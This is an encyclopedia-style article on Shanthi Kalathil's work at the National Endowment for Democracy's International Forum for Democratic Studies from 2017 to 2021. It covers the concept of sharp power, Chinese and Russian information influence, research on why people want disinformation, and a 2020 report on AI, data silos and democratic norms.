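# Shanthi Kalathil's work on technology and democracy at the International Forum for Democratic Studies, 2017 to 2021

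## The Forum, Kalathil and the idea of sharp power, 2017 to 2018

Shanthi Kalathil is an American foreign policy analyst and former journalist. She led the International Forum for Democratic Studies (the Forum), a research centre in Washington, from 2017 until January 2021, when she left for a post at the White House. In those years the Forum's writers argued that authoritarian governments, above all those of China and Russia, were shaping the world's information, data, artificial intelligence and technical standards in ways that weaken democracy. They made this argument in testimony, reports and articles. Kalathil wrote some of these alone, wrote some with colleagues, and only supervised others.

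The Forum belongs to the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private foundation that gets most of its money from the US Congress and supports democratic groups abroad. The Forum's own work is research and discussion, and NED's *About the International Forum for Democratic Studies* lists reports, events, and fellowships for activists and scholars. The funding matters here because the Forum studied the influence of America's rivals while Congress was paying its parent organization to have influence abroad.

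NED also publishes the *Journal of Democracy*, a quarterly with its own editors. The Journal is separate from the Forum but has close ties to it. In January 2018 it printed extracts from a Forum report in its *Documents on Democracy* (2018) pages, and Forum staff wrote for it regularly, so an article there is not independent confirmation of the Forum's views.

Kalathil was the Forum's director by May 2017 and later its senior director. As senior director, she oversaw work on "authoritarian challenges to democracy in the information age", according to *Shanthi Kalathil*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security. Christopher Walker, NED's vice-president for studies and analysis from 2016 to 2025, was senior to her and did more than anyone to develop sharp power, the concept for which the Forum became known.

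### What Kalathil argued before the term existed

Kalathil reported from Hong Kong for the *Asian Wall Street Journal* in the late 1990s and joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, in 2000. Many people then expected the internet to loosen authoritarian rule largely by itself. In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), she and Taylor C. Boas tested that expectation in eight countries: China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. They found governments that promoted the internet while steering it to their own ends. China's government, for instance, expanded access while filtering content, monitoring users and encouraging them to censor themselves. Reviewing the book in *The China Quarterly*, Christopher R. Hughes welcomed that it looked beyond a simple contest between dissidents and the state, but thought its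 coverage of China too limited.

That book dealt mostly with what governments did at home. In March 2017 Kalathil published *Beyond the Great Firewall* with NED's Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA). It examined what China did abroad through international news, internet governance and Hollywood.

In December 2017, Kalathil described to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China how a system for controlling people at home turns into influence over people elsewhere. NED posted her testimony as *Shanthi Kalathil Testifies Before CECC on "The Long Arm of China"* (2017). She compared the Chinese internet to a walled garden whose gardener lets some flowers bloom profusely and pulls out anything he considers a weed. The garden is colourful, but it contains only what he likes.

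The Chinese state censors the internet through its "Great Firewall" and has a growing capacity for surveillance. Kalathil cited 170 million cameras already in place and an estimated 400 million more to come within three years. The state also makes companies responsible for what their users post, and users learn to censor themselves. Officials drown out awkward subjects with fabricated social media comments, roughly 448 million a year according to research Kalathil cited. In *Statement by Shanthi Kalathil*, delivered to a House of Representatives subcommittee in March 2018, Kalathil (2018) added that control also depends on commercial interests. The Communist Party controls or co-opts the network, the regulators and the private sector, so that the interests of the people who build the internet in China align with its own, or at least do not conflict with them.

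Most of these methods can also work on foreigners, provided the Party has something they want, usually access to Chinese customers, visas or officials. In 2012, the censors used the domestic firewall to threaten foreign newsrooms. As Kalathil recounted in her CIMA report, the government blocked the websites of the *New York Times* and Bloomberg after both had reported on the finances of Chinese leaders' relatives. The *Times* lost money on its new Chinese site, and Bloomberg reportedly held back a video that was to accompany its article.

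The same mechanism operates in Hollywood, but with a reward instead of a punishment. Kalathil (2017) described it in *Media and Beyond*, her May 2017 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. China had a strict quota on foreign films, but co-productions with Chinese companies were exempt and gave the foreign studio a larger share of the takings. Censors had to approve every film. Studios therefore placed Chinese products, cast Chinese stars, cut sensitive material or wrote in flattering scenes. A few years earlier, they had made such changes after filming and only for the Chinese release. By 2017, she said, they were making them from the conception of a film onward, so audiences everywhere got the version that suited Beijing's censors.

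The third route is international rule-making. Civil society groups, engineers, companies and governments have traditionally shared in running the internet, under what is known as the multistakeholder model. China and Russia prefer a multilateral model, in which states decide, and also promote "internet sovereignty" or cybersovereignty, the doctrine that each state should control the internet within its borders. At a 2012 conference on telecommunications rules, 89 countries signed a revised treaty that the United States opposed, and 55 rejected it. In 2015, at a UN review of internet policy, China got "multilateral" into the final document but failed to get "freedom of expression" and "democratic" removed.

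The evidence for these routes is uneven. The blocked websites and the treaty votes are documented. Kalathil was more tentative about Chinese technology companies. She told the commission in May 2017 that they "may bring features of the Chinese Internet with them", and pointed to the messaging service WeChat, whose servers in China fall under Chinese censorship and surveillance law. She doubted that the firms meant to harm their foreign customers. She also reported failures, including the lukewarm worldwide reception of the co-production *The Great Wall* and Chinese state media's still clunky English-language Twitter feeds.

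In *Beyond the Great Firewall*, Kalathil wrote that the term "soft power" did not go far enough. She tried out "smart power", a mixture of hard and soft power, and "comprehensive power", a term from the China scholar David Shambaugh. Nine months later her colleagues proposed "sharp power".

### The December 2017 report

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" in 1990. In *The Future of American Soft Power* (Social Europe, 2025), he divided the ways of getting others to do what you want into coercion, payment and attraction. Coercion and payment are hard power, while attraction is soft power and comes from a country's culture, political values and foreign policies.

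Over time many commentators came to use "soft power" for anything short of military force. Walker and Jessica Ludwig, a research officer at the Forum, criticized this usage in their introduction to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Sharp Power* (2017). They proposed the term "sharp power" for authoritarian influence that would "pierce, penetrate, or perforate" the political and information environments of other countries. Walker's *Journal of Democracy* article *What Is "Sharp Power"?* (2018) defines the term more fully as power that limits free expression and distorts politics, typically through censorship or through manipulation that weakens independent institutions.

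Their case for a new term rested on how to judge success, and it is a good argument whatever one thinks of the term. If Beijing wants critics to keep quiet and Moscow wants voters to distrust their own governments, both can succeed while remaining unpopular, and polls of their popularity measure the wrong thing. An analyst thinking in terms of soft power would assume that both wanted to be liked, see from polls in the democracies that they mostly were not, and conclude that the money was wasted and nobody need worry.

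The research behind the report came from think tanks in Argentina, Poland and Slovakia. Juan Pablo Cardenal wrote on Argentina and Peru, Jacek Kucharczyk on Poland, and Grigorij Mesežnikov and Gabriela Pleschová on Slovakia. Kalathil was not the lead author and wrote none of the chapters. The Forum held its planning meetings with the researchers in May 2016 and January 2017, before her first recorded appearance as director. Walker and Ludwig cited *Beyond the Great Firewall* in a note.

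All four countries were young democracies that the monitoring group Freedom House rated "Free", and all were in regions where both China and Russia had invested heavily. In each country, the researchers inventoried Chinese and Russian activity in the media, universities, culture and think tanks. They gathered earlier research, interviewed journalists, academics, students and officials, surveyed themes in the press and on social media, and looked at the programs cultural and research institutions were offering.

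Much of what the researchers found in Latin America was Chinese state material carried by local media. Private newspapers in Argentina ran *China Watch*, a supplement from the state-owned *China Daily*, and Peruvian public television showed Chinese state documentaries in prime time during a 2016 summit. The four countries had thirteen Confucius Institutes between them, which are Chinese-run language and culture centres inside host universities. Much of the institutes' activity looked harmless, but soon after Slovakia's president met the Dalai Lama, one institute there joined the Chinese embassy in sponsoring an exhibition called "A Chinese Story: Chinese Tibet". In Argentina, the two host universities, both public, paid half the institutes' running costs.

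Russia had less money than China and a different aim. Walker and Ludwig said that Beijing tried to raise its own profile while Moscow tried to drag down its democratic adversaries. Few people in Central Europe watched or read Russian state media directly, but local websites picked up its stories, which then reached readers who would have distrusted a Russian source. The messaging stressed Slavic kinship in Slovakia, but in Poland, where that would have had little appeal, it stressed the defence of traditional values against liberal Europe.

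An inventory of a government's activities cannot show what difference they made. The National Endowment for Democracy report acknowledged that nobody could assess foreign influence "in isolation from the genuinely domestic dynamics" of a democracy, and Kucharczyk attributed Poland's democratic decline primarily to local causes. The researchers also did not inventory American, German or French programmes in the same four countries, a limit the report did not discuss. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell which practices are peculiar to authoritarian states and which are ordinary cultural diplomacy.

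The term spread quickly all the same. The Forum launched the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) report *Sharp Power* with a conference on 6 December 2017, and the press list on the report's page includes two pieces in *The Economist* from the following week. NED's *2017 Annual Report* says that NED had used its research "to change the way the authoritarian threat is understood".

### Kalathil's work in 2018

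Kalathil adopted the new vocabulary in her March 2018 House testimony, citing the report's claim that authoritarian regimes project abroad the values they live by at home. She mainly criticized what she called the "greater good" argument. In 2017 Cambridge University Press had agreed to block readers in China from seeing articles on subjects such as Tibet and the Tiananmen massacre, but it reversed the decision after academics protested. Springer Nature went ahead with a similar arrangement, arguing that censoring a small percentage of its content would let it keep the rest available.

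That trade seems reasonable on its face. Kalathil answered that the Party cares about whether an institution will compromise at all, not about percentages, and that each compromise gives Chinese officials more say over the terms of free expression inside democracies. Her answer explains why small concessions might matter, but it depends on a reading of the Party's thinking for which she offered no direct evidence. It also leaves the publisher's question unresolved, since scholars in China lose something when a press pulls out altogether.

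She was equally worried about how democracies might respond. She said that measures that stirred up xenophobia or restricted pluralism would support the Party's claim that democracies are hypocritical. She therefore proposed mild measures: disclosure of agreements with Confucius Institutes, support for independent reporting on China in countries with few China experts, voluntary industry codes, and common positions among publishers and universities so that Beijing could not pressure them one at a time.

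In April 2018 the *Journal of Democracy* published her article "China in Xi's 'New Era': Redefining Development", about how China was changing the norms of development aid. Her earlier research on media aid gives an example. Western donors usually fund editorial independence and the training of reporters to hold the powerful to account. China paid for transmitters, satellites, content and study trips, and promoted "constructive journalism", which plays down bad news about governments, including China's. Ugandan journalists who took its courses said the lectures covered Chinese history and politics more than practical skills.

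In Ethiopia, the Chinese company ZTE helped fund the expansion of a network that prioritised communication between central and local officials over citizens' access to information. In Zambia, Chinese money extended the signal of a public broadcaster whose coverage, according to independent analysis, favoured the ruling party. Kalathil's account does not show that the money caused this bias, but the money brought the biased coverage to more listeners and came with none of the conditions that a Western donor might have attached.

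Later that year she wrote two essays with Walker and Ludwig for general readers. "How Democracies Can Fight Authoritarian Sharp Power" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in August. "Forget Hearts and Minds" (Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig 2018) followed in *Foreign Policy* in September, under the line "Soft power is out; sharp power is in." Kalathil first appears in these essays as a co-author of the sharp power argument, which the three extended to technology in 2020.

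### The dispute over the term

Nye accepted that sharp power was dangerous, but in *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, a January 2018 essay, he called it "a new term that describes an old threat". He used truth and openness to distinguish soft power from sharp power. In *China's Soft and Sharp Power*, a column from the same month, he classed the state news agency Xinhua's open broadcasting as soft power and China Radio International's covert backing of foreign stations as sharp power. (Reuters had reported in 2015 that a subsidiary of China Radio International owned 60 per cent of an American company that leased airtime on US stations.) Nye thought the best defence was to expose such efforts, and he warned that democracies which copied authoritarian methods would squander their main advantage. In *Soft power* (2021), he used sharp power to illustrate the boundary between coercion and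 voluntary choice.

Nye's line applies to any government, so a democracy that secretly funds a radio station abroad has crossed it. It is less clear that the Forum's version works this way, and the main objection to the concept is that people may call the same conduct soft when a democracy does it and sharp when an autocracy does. Justin Kempf, the host of a podcast on democracy, raised this objection with Walker in April 2026, in Democracy Paradox's *Christopher Walker Revisits Sharp Power*. Walker replied that what matters is the effect of the engagement and how a government exercises its power. On his account, Radio Free Europe widens debate, while China's state network CGTN sidelines every view but one.

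Logically, this answers the objection, because a democracy could in principle fail a test of effects. The test also fits Walker's best cases. In 2014 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation agreed to drop news that Beijing disliked from its Mandarin service in return for access to Chinese audiences. Listeners in Australia lost reporting they would otherwise have had, which one can see without knowing anything about how China is governed.

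But Walker did not keep to the test. He distinguished CGTN from Radio Free Europe by who controls it, a political power without "meaningful checks", which is a fact about the regime. The earlier texts also emphasize the regime. Walker and Ludwig wrote in 2017 that the Chinese and Russian political systems "invariably and fundamentally color their efforts", and Walker predicted in 2018 that both countries would keep projecting sharp power for as long as they remained unfree. He allowed in the same article that one country can wield both kinds of power, but his examples of sharp power all came from authoritarian states. Kempf raised a hard case from a democracy, the British broadcasts that Sefton Delmer designed to manipulate German listeners during the Second World War. Walker responded by discussing what democracies should do now and did not say whether Delmer's broadcasts were sharp power.

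He could fairly reply that a government that censors everything at home is more likely to censor abroad, so the type of regime can be good evidence about effects without being part of the definition. That would make the Forum's focus on China and Russia a sensible guess about where to look. But someone would still have to measure the effects of both democracies' and autocracies' programmes, and the 2017 report measured neither.

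Whether Hollywood's deal with Beijing counts as sharp power depends on the definition. The studios openly made the deal for money, and nobody deceived them. It is payment, an old form of hard power, under Nye's definitions, but sharp power under Walker's because films lost content that Beijing disliked. Unlike Nye's classification, Walker's test accounts for the harm to filmgoers in other countries, who had no part in the deal. It would also cover a democracy that used its market in the same way.

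## Disinformation and technology become the main concern, 2018 to 2020

The 2017 report mostly concerned institutions such as newspapers, universities and think tanks. Over the next three years the Forum paid more attention to the digital systems that carry news and opinion, and by 2020 to the equipment, data and rules those systems depend on. Kalathil ran the Forum throughout this change, but Dean Jackson, a program officer, did much of the disinformation research. The National Endowment for Democracy's newsletter *Disinformation Roundup* credits Jackson with creating the Forum's programme on the "information space", meaning the whole environment in which people find and share information.

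### Why people want disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading material that people spread on purpose, unlike misinformation, which they spread without knowing it is wrong. In 2018 American and European attention was largely on Russia. In a National Endowment for Democracy brief published that May, Jackson called Moscow "merely the most prominent purveyor" and gave examples from other countries. South Korea's intelligence service had generated more than 1.2 million Twitter messages to help one candidate in the 2012 presidential election. Rival factions in Kenya's 2017 election had hired influencers and run large numbers of bots, or automated accounts. In South Africa, wealthy industrialists had paid a British public relations firm to distract people from corruption by inflaming racial divisions.

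No foreign autocracy was behind any of these campaigns. Jackson wanted analysts to look beyond any single hostile government and study the weaknesses that anyone could exploit, including the economics of digital advertising. This is in slight tension with the idea of sharp power, which the Forum had introduced five months earlier to describe what authoritarian states do abroad.

Jackson went further that August in *The 'Demand Side' of the Disinformation Crisis*, a National Endowment for Democracy brief. Some of the audience for false stories does not want the truth, although people who debunk the stories usually assume that the audience does and was misled by bad luck. In one experiment that Jackson cited, participants were no more likely to read balanced information when rewarded for accuracy than when rewarded for defending an existing opinion. Other people admitted to sharing stories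 they knew or believed to be untrue, perhaps to show which side they were on. Jackson was cautious about the popular theory that social media traps everyone in an echo chamber, because the studies contradicted one another. Together they suggested that a small group of heavy news consumers seeks out partisan material and may influence less interested friends.

The Forum then commissioned a longer paper on the subject, with Jackson as lead editor. *Demand for Deceit* (Woolley and Joseff, 2020) divides the psychological drivers into "passive" ones, which need no conscious reasoning, and "active" ones, which operate while a person is thinking about what to believe. Kalathil had a small part in the work. Woolley and Joseff thanked her among other Forum staff, and she and Walker interviewed Woolley on the Forum's podcast, Power 3.0.

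The first passive driver is truth bias, people's default assumption that what they hear is credible. Checking everything would be exhausting, and people are easiest to fool when busy or distracted. Repetition makes a claim familiar, and familiar claims feel more credible, even outlandish ones. Material that provokes fear, disgust or anger spreads further than material that makes people sad. Suggestion can also distort memory. In a well-known experiment, people who had seen a car accident and later heard that the cars had "smashed" together remembered broken glass that was never there. A false belief can also keep shaping a person's judgement after the evidence for it has been discredited, which psychologists call belief perseverance.

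The active drivers include confirmation bias, which leads people to look for information that supports their beliefs, and disconfirmation bias, which leads them to argue against information that does not. People also favour their own group and follow what they take to be the majority view. Some publicly endorse a claim they privately reject because of social pressure to do so.

This limits fact-checking. Corrections often do not reach the people who saw the falsehood, and those who do see a correction may want to keep their belief. Even when a correction persuades people, it may not change what they do. Woolley and Joseff cited research in which fact-checks were unlikely to change anyone's vote.

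The two reported a dispute they could not settle about why people believe false news, and how pessimistic to be depends on the answer. In an experiment published in 2010, conservatives who believed that tax cuts raise government revenue held the belief more firmly after reading evidence against it. Later researchers had trouble finding this "backfire effect". Some psychologists thought that most people who fall for false news are not thinking very hard. If that is right, corrections and prompts to slow down should help most readers, and the committed partisans who resist them are a minority. If people mainly reason towards the conclusions they want, better information will do much less. Fact-checking can also influence the people who make the claims. In a 2015 study, American state legislators who received a letter about the reputational risks of misleading claims were substantially less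 likely to get a negative fact-check afterwards.

Two fact-checking projects in Mexico illustrate the difference partisanship might make. After the September 2017 earthquake, journalists set up Verificado 19S, which used more than 250 volunteers to check reports of damage and requests for help. Its page had 4.5 million views within four days, and nobody had a political reason to disbelieve it. Its successor, Verificado 2018, checked claims about that year's elections, and about 80 per cent of the false stories it examined concerned one candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. It published 400 posts and 50 videos and ran a WhatsApp hotline. But its website had only about five million visits and its WhatsApp channel 10,000 subscribers, while 56.6 million people voted in the election.

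The other case was North Macedonia's referendum of September 2018 on changing the country's name, a change that would clear the way to joining NATO. Opponents organized a boycott, with help from bots and Russian state media. Turnout was 37 per cent, and about 90 per cent of voters said yes. Woolley and Joseff suggested that social pressure had made voters uncomfortable about turning out or stating their views. That may be so, but domestic opposition groups were campaigning openly for the same boycott, and most of the stories from Russia's Sputnik drew very few reactions on Facebook. Woolley and Joseff did not measure the psychological drivers in either country, and described their accounts as inference from known details and from "analogous psychology studies".

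They also expected artificial intelligence to produce chatbots that could match a target's personality and adjust a message in real time, and they worried about deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. But a video does not need to be technically impressive to convince viewers who want to believe it. They noted that a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi had caused great division after someone merely slowed it down to make her seem to slur her words.

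### Platforms, and the Forum's public events

In a January 2019 *Journal of Democracy* essay, "The Road to Digital Unfreedom: Three Painful Truths About Social Media", Ronald Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, attributed much of the problem to social media companies' business model. He argued that the companies make their money by collecting personal data and selling advertising, so they design their products to hold people's attention, and the same designs help anyone who wants to spread confusion. Deibert wrote that a flood of information drives people to "cognitive shortcuts", in a passage that appeared in the National Endowment for Democracy's *International Forum for Democratic Studies March 2019 Newsletter* (2019).

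Deibert presented the argument at a Forum event on 19 March 2019, also called *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (National Endowment for Democracy, 2019). Xiao Qiang, the editor of China Digital Times, spoke about surveillance under Xi Jinping, Kalathil commented, and Walker moderated. The Forum held several other public discussions of technology in these years. According to a National Endowment for Democracy listing, the Pakistani journalist Nadeem F. Paracha spoke on 19 June 2018 about viral hoaxes and rumours. George Sarpong, a visiting fellow, spoke on 14 February 2019 about the move to digital broadcasting in Africa and how governments could use it to undermine democratic principles. On 10 June 2020 Kalathil moderated a discussion of *Lie Machines*, by Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute. The panellists were Howard, Laura Rosenberger of the Alliance for Securing Democracy and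 Daniel Arnaudo of the National Democratic Institute (Social Science Research Council, 2020).

The Forum also addressed AI early. In August 2018 it published Jackson's interview with Vidushi Marda about machine learning and human rights. By late that year it had asked five experts how deepfakes would change disinformation, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Democracy Research News November 2018* (2018).

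### "The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power"

The Forum's leaders made technology part of their main argument in January 2020. In *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power*, Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig (2020) called technology perhaps the most pivotal domain for the future of democracy.

Authoritarian governments first develop methods of control at home and then use them abroad. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" known for its part in the 2016 American election, mainly harassed Vladimir Putin's opponents inside Russia. China had long paid people to manipulate online discussion on the mainland, and observers believed its trolls were behind many misleading posts before Taiwan's local elections in November 2018.

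Chinese and Russian companies sold surveillance systems abroad, including to democracies. Huawei had "safe city" projects, which combine cameras with police software, in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Russian firms sold equipment modelled on SORM, a system that gives the Russian authorities copies of all internet traffic. In Ecuador, Huawei and a Chinese state-owned company built a camera network called ECU 911 with a loan from Beijing. Officials presented it as a tool for policing and emergencies, but the *New York Times* found that the intelligence agency could also see the footage. Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig added that Chinese suppliers might gain access to the data their systems process abroad and use it to improve their products.

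The last step concerns international rules, where Russia had used treaty proposals and intergovernmental meetings to promote a definition of cybersecurity that covers control of information as well as protection from hacking. A government that adopts this definition can describe censorship as a security measure. The three thought cybersovereignty, once dismissed as "a dictator's pipe dream", was becoming the normal view of the internet.

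The evidence for the first step is better for Russia than for China, where much of it is suspicion. For example, the article opens with more than a thousand slanted edits to Wikipedia pages about China, but the BBC, which reported them, could not prove who was responsible. A weakness of the second step is that selling a camera to a city in Spain does not give the seller power over the people it films. In Ecuador, the country's own agency watched the footage.

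Walker and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that autocracies "cannot simply will into existence overseas replicas of their surveillance states", because what a technology does depends on the people who use it, on legal safeguards, and on whether democracies defend their values in international bodies. They also denied that technology from democracies inherently favors freedom, and said that the advantage of open societies is public argument. Their examples were San Francisco's restrictions on facial recognition by city agencies and the outcry over Google's work on a censored search engine for China.

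This is an important concession, because it moves much of the explanation from the seller to the buyer. A city with weak oversight could misuse an American camera too. The article's claim survives in a reduced form: Chinese and Russian products carry an additional risk, through access to data and censorship built into the service, and that risk is greatest where local institutions are least able to notice it. TikTok is the best example in the article, since leaked documents showed that the Chinese-owned company had told moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square or Tibetan independence. (TikTok claimed that it had since replaced those instructions.)

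In 2018, Kalathil had proposed common standards among institutions and more expertise on authoritarian regimes. Most of the recommended response extended these proposals to technology. The main addition was that civil society should help examine how governments use imported surveillance systems.

### Kalathil on digital influence operations

Kalathil's own fullest statement was *The Evolution of Authoritarian Digital Influence*, published on 21 October 2020 in *PRISM*, a journal of the US National Defense University. Kalathil (2020) used "digital influence operations" to mean the digital activity that authoritarian regimes most commonly use across borders to "manipulate, censor, and degrade the integrity of the information space". As well as bots, the term covers owning a news site, pressuring advertisers and censoring a platform. She excluded hacking and purely domestic campaigns.

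She described how governments' disinformation methods differed. Russia's military intelligence service had updated old techniques, including "narrative laundering", in which a made-up story gains respectability as one outlet after another repeats it. In Turkey, pro-Russian operations used accurate information but removed the context, and in parts of Africa they relied on local subcontractors, which made them harder to trace. Iran tended to exaggerate its moral authority instead of sowing confusion. Facebook had linked about 2,200 accounts, pages and other assets to Iranian operations, and Twitter had identified about 8,000 accounts that had posted about 8.5 million messages. Saudi Arabia specialized in harassing its critics, including the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before his murder. In December 2019 Twitter removed 88,000 accounts that the Saudi marketing company Smaat had been managing.

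Kalathil thought China had the broadest aims because it sought to influence the internet's infrastructure, standards and governance as well as what people posted. Its covert work on Western platforms was often less impressive. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that a network that attacked the Hong Kong protesters online in 2019 had been hastily assembled, though its accounts suggested at least two years of earlier activity.

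The pandemic created an opportunity for all of them. The Forum began asking experts about the pandemic in April 2020, in the National Endowment for Democracy's *What Does COVID-19 Reveal About Mis- and Disinformation in Times of Crisis* (2020), and started a series of workshops in June. Jackson (2021) later drew on those workshops in *Sickness and Health in the Information Space*.

Kalathil's most detailed example was Italy. The virus struck there early, and Italy was the first major European state to have joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. On 12 March 2020 a Chinese charter flight brought a nine-member aid team and 31 tons of medical supplies to Rome. According to an analysis by the Italian magazine *Formiche* that Kalathil cited, bots posted nearly half of the tweets tagged #forzaCinaeItalia ("Go China, go Italy") and more than a third of those tagged #grazieCina ("thank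 you China") between 11 and 23 March. Bots also spread a video supposedly showing Italians chanting their thanks to China from their windows. Official Chinese accounts shared the video, and fact-checkers later debunked it.

Russia sent aid and publicity too. One YouTube video about whether someone was "mysteriously boycotting" Russian help had more than 25,000 views. Another showed an Italian man replacing a European Union flag with a Russian one. Kalathil acknowledged that many Italians were sincerely grateful and that the operations amplified this feeling, so there was little for fact-checkers to correct.

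The bot shares are good evidence that somebody was inflating the hashtags, but they do not show who ran the bots, how many Italians saw the tweets or whether anyone thought better of China as a result. A high share can even suggest that the campaign had little influence, since a hashtag that depends on bots for half its traffic has not attracted many people. The 25,000 views were also a small audience in a country of about 60 million.

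### Did any of it work?

Kalathil conceded that impact was "a tricky one" and that the methods for measuring it were still developing. Researchers could track how far a message travelled but not yet how it changed people's opinions. She offered a correlation from Serbia, which China had been "blanketing" with information and other kinds of influence. Four in ten Serbs believed that China was Serbia's biggest donor, but the biggest was the European Union. Her source was a tweet by the analyst Mikko Huotari, who attributed the figure to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Without an earlier poll or a comparison country, it is impossible to tell whether Chinese operations caused the mistake. Serbian politicians and newspapers could have produced the same result by praising China on their own initiative.

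Researchers have since measured some effects directly, and those of social media campaigns are mostly modest. Gregory Eady and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users and worked out which posts from Russian accounts they could have seen during the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. The study covers only one platform and one election, but the Russian campaign it examined did the most to create the alarm.

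So far, generative AI has most clearly helped propagandists produce more material. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. After adopting them, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Conversations with chatbots may be more powerful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots, which shifted their opinions. Training a model to persuade made much more difference than tailoring its arguments to the individual, so Woolley and Joseff were right to worry about chatbots but probably put too much weight on personal profiles. However, the participants had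 agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and a foreign government would first have to get people to do that.

Another difficulty is that some of the states running these operations are democracies. Kalathil relied on a 2019 inventory by the Oxford Internet Institute, which listed seven states that used social media manipulation for foreign influence: China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. She pointed out that Freedom House rated five of them "Not Free" and one "Partly Free". The seventh, India, was then rated "Free". She also cited a list of twelve countries, including Israel, that invested heavily in such operations.

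Autocracies dominate the list of seven, which supports her decision to concentrate on them. But her definition mentions only authoritarian regimes, so it would exclude an Indian campaign that used the same fake accounts, however harmful. The counts also depend on what platforms detect and disclose, because much of the research she cited came from companies' actions against accounts.

Kalathil's proposals depended less on the type of regime than her definition did. She thought governments had been treating the problem either as a security matter or as one for the technology companies, and that neither approach could solve it alone. She was wary of making platforms liable for everything their users post, which civil society groups feared would discourage legitimate speech. She was more interested in design changes that Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman had suggested at the German Marshall Fund,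 such as limiting how often people can forward a message, prompting them to read an article before sharing it, and labelling sources more clearly. Kornbluh and Goodman also wanted stronger privacy law to make it harder to target individuals. Kalathil supported labels for authoritarian state media too, but these would affect only a few governments' outlets, while a limit on forwarding slows false rumours from any source.

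## The 2020 report on artificial intelligence and democratic norms

In August 2020, two months before Kalathil's article on digital influence appeared, the Forum published Nicholas Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms* (2020), its main work on AI from her years as director. Wright, a neuroscientist and former hospital neurologist who studies decision making in international conflict, asked how democracies could benefit from AI and large-scale data collection without building something a future government could use to control them. The Forum thanked Kalathil, along with Walker, Ludwig and others at NED, for unspecified contributions. The Smith Richardson Foundation helped to pay for the work, and according to a notice at the front, the views are Wright's own and not necessarily NED's. The report therefore shows what the Forum chose to publish under Kalathil but is only weak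 evidence of her own views.

The report belongs to a series called Sharp Power and Democratic Resilience, which the Forum launched at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020. The National Endowment for Democracy's *About the Sharp Power and Democratic Resilience Series* lists the series' four areas of concern: the media and information space, intellectual inquiry, the principles that govern technology, and state-driven capital, meaning money that authoritarian governments invest for political ends. The series has two papers on each area. The other technology paper, by Samantha Hoffman on China's use of "smart city" systems, came out in April 2021, after Kalathil had left.

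### Affordances and two kinds of data

Wright, who returned to frontline medicine during the pandemic, did not think surveillance was bad in itself. Nineteenth-century Britain needed inspectors and statistics to protect factory workers and control infectious disease, and it became steadily more democratic as it built them up. But he worried about the other uses of a system built for a good purpose. He called these uses affordances, a term from psychology for the possibilities for action that a tool offers its user. A network that records who has met an infected person could also record who has met an opposition leader, even if its designers never considered that use.

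Wright was most concerned about what combining two kinds of data makes possible. "Broad data" is the mass of information that people generate through their phones and online accounts. "Ground truth" data consists of more reliable records, such as tax returns, medical files, police records and bank statements. Wright argued that ground truth data can serve as labels for broad data.

Suppose a government wants to know who is likely to join a protest. Phone records alone show millions of patterns of movement, but not which ones matter. Police files identify people arrested at earlier protests. A model trained on both can learn what those people's phone records had in common, then pick out others with similar records who have never been in trouble with the police.

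Governments usually hold the ground truth records or decide who may see them, so Wright thought merging the two was the critical step. His main example was Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities feed many kinds of data into an "Integrated Joint Operations Platform" that they use to monitor and detain Uyghurs. Leaked instructions for the camps call for "one person, one file". The instructions are good evidence that officials wanted to combine their records, but they don't show how accurate any prediction was, and a state willing to detain people on that scale may not care much about accuracy.

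### The case for data silos

A data silo is a store of data that an organization keeps apart from its other data. Most advice to governments and companies is to break silos down. Wright cited World Bank reports, the *Harvard Business Review* and a bestseller by the software entrepreneur Thomas Siebel, and called this conventional wisdom "dangerous". Democracies deliberately divide power among branches of government, even though this makes decisions slower and messier, because a single centre of power is easier to abuse. He thought data should be divided for the same reason. A tax office can do its job without seeing anyone's medical records. When one agency needs another's data, it should get permission case by case.

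Wright's worked example was contact tracing. To control an epidemic, health workers have to record where infected people have been and whom they have met, as they have done since the 1850s. Wright wanted them to collect this information but protect it rigorously, keep it separate from all other government and private data, and destroy it when they no longer needed it, "despite the temptation to keep it". Separation stops the police or the tax office from linking the records to their own, and deletion protects people from a later government that might use the records differently.

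This is sensible for contact tracing, where the need for the data ends with the epidemic. In a harder case, health researchers might reasonably want to link the tracing records to hospital files to learn who falls seriously ill. Wright's rule would allow this with "appropriate permissions", but he did not say who should grant them or on what grounds. He left such distinctions for civil society experts to help work out.

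Wright also argued that silos limit the damage from hacking. Chinese hackers had stolen intimate data on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and he thought separate storage would have made the theft much less severe. He was probably right, but the hackers stole the data from a single agency. Keeping that agency's data separate from the rest of the government's would not have helped, so the example supports dividing data within an agency more than it supports separating data between agencies.

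### Democratic digital sovereignty

Wright proposed taking the term "digital sovereignty" back from authoritarian governments and redefining it as the ordinary authority every state has within its borders, applied online. Only states can tax foreign technology companies or make them answer to courts and elected legislatures. He did not want democracies to respond to Chinese and Russian cybersovereignty by defending a borderless internet where anything goes, because he thought authoritarians could argue their case more easily if those were the only two choices.

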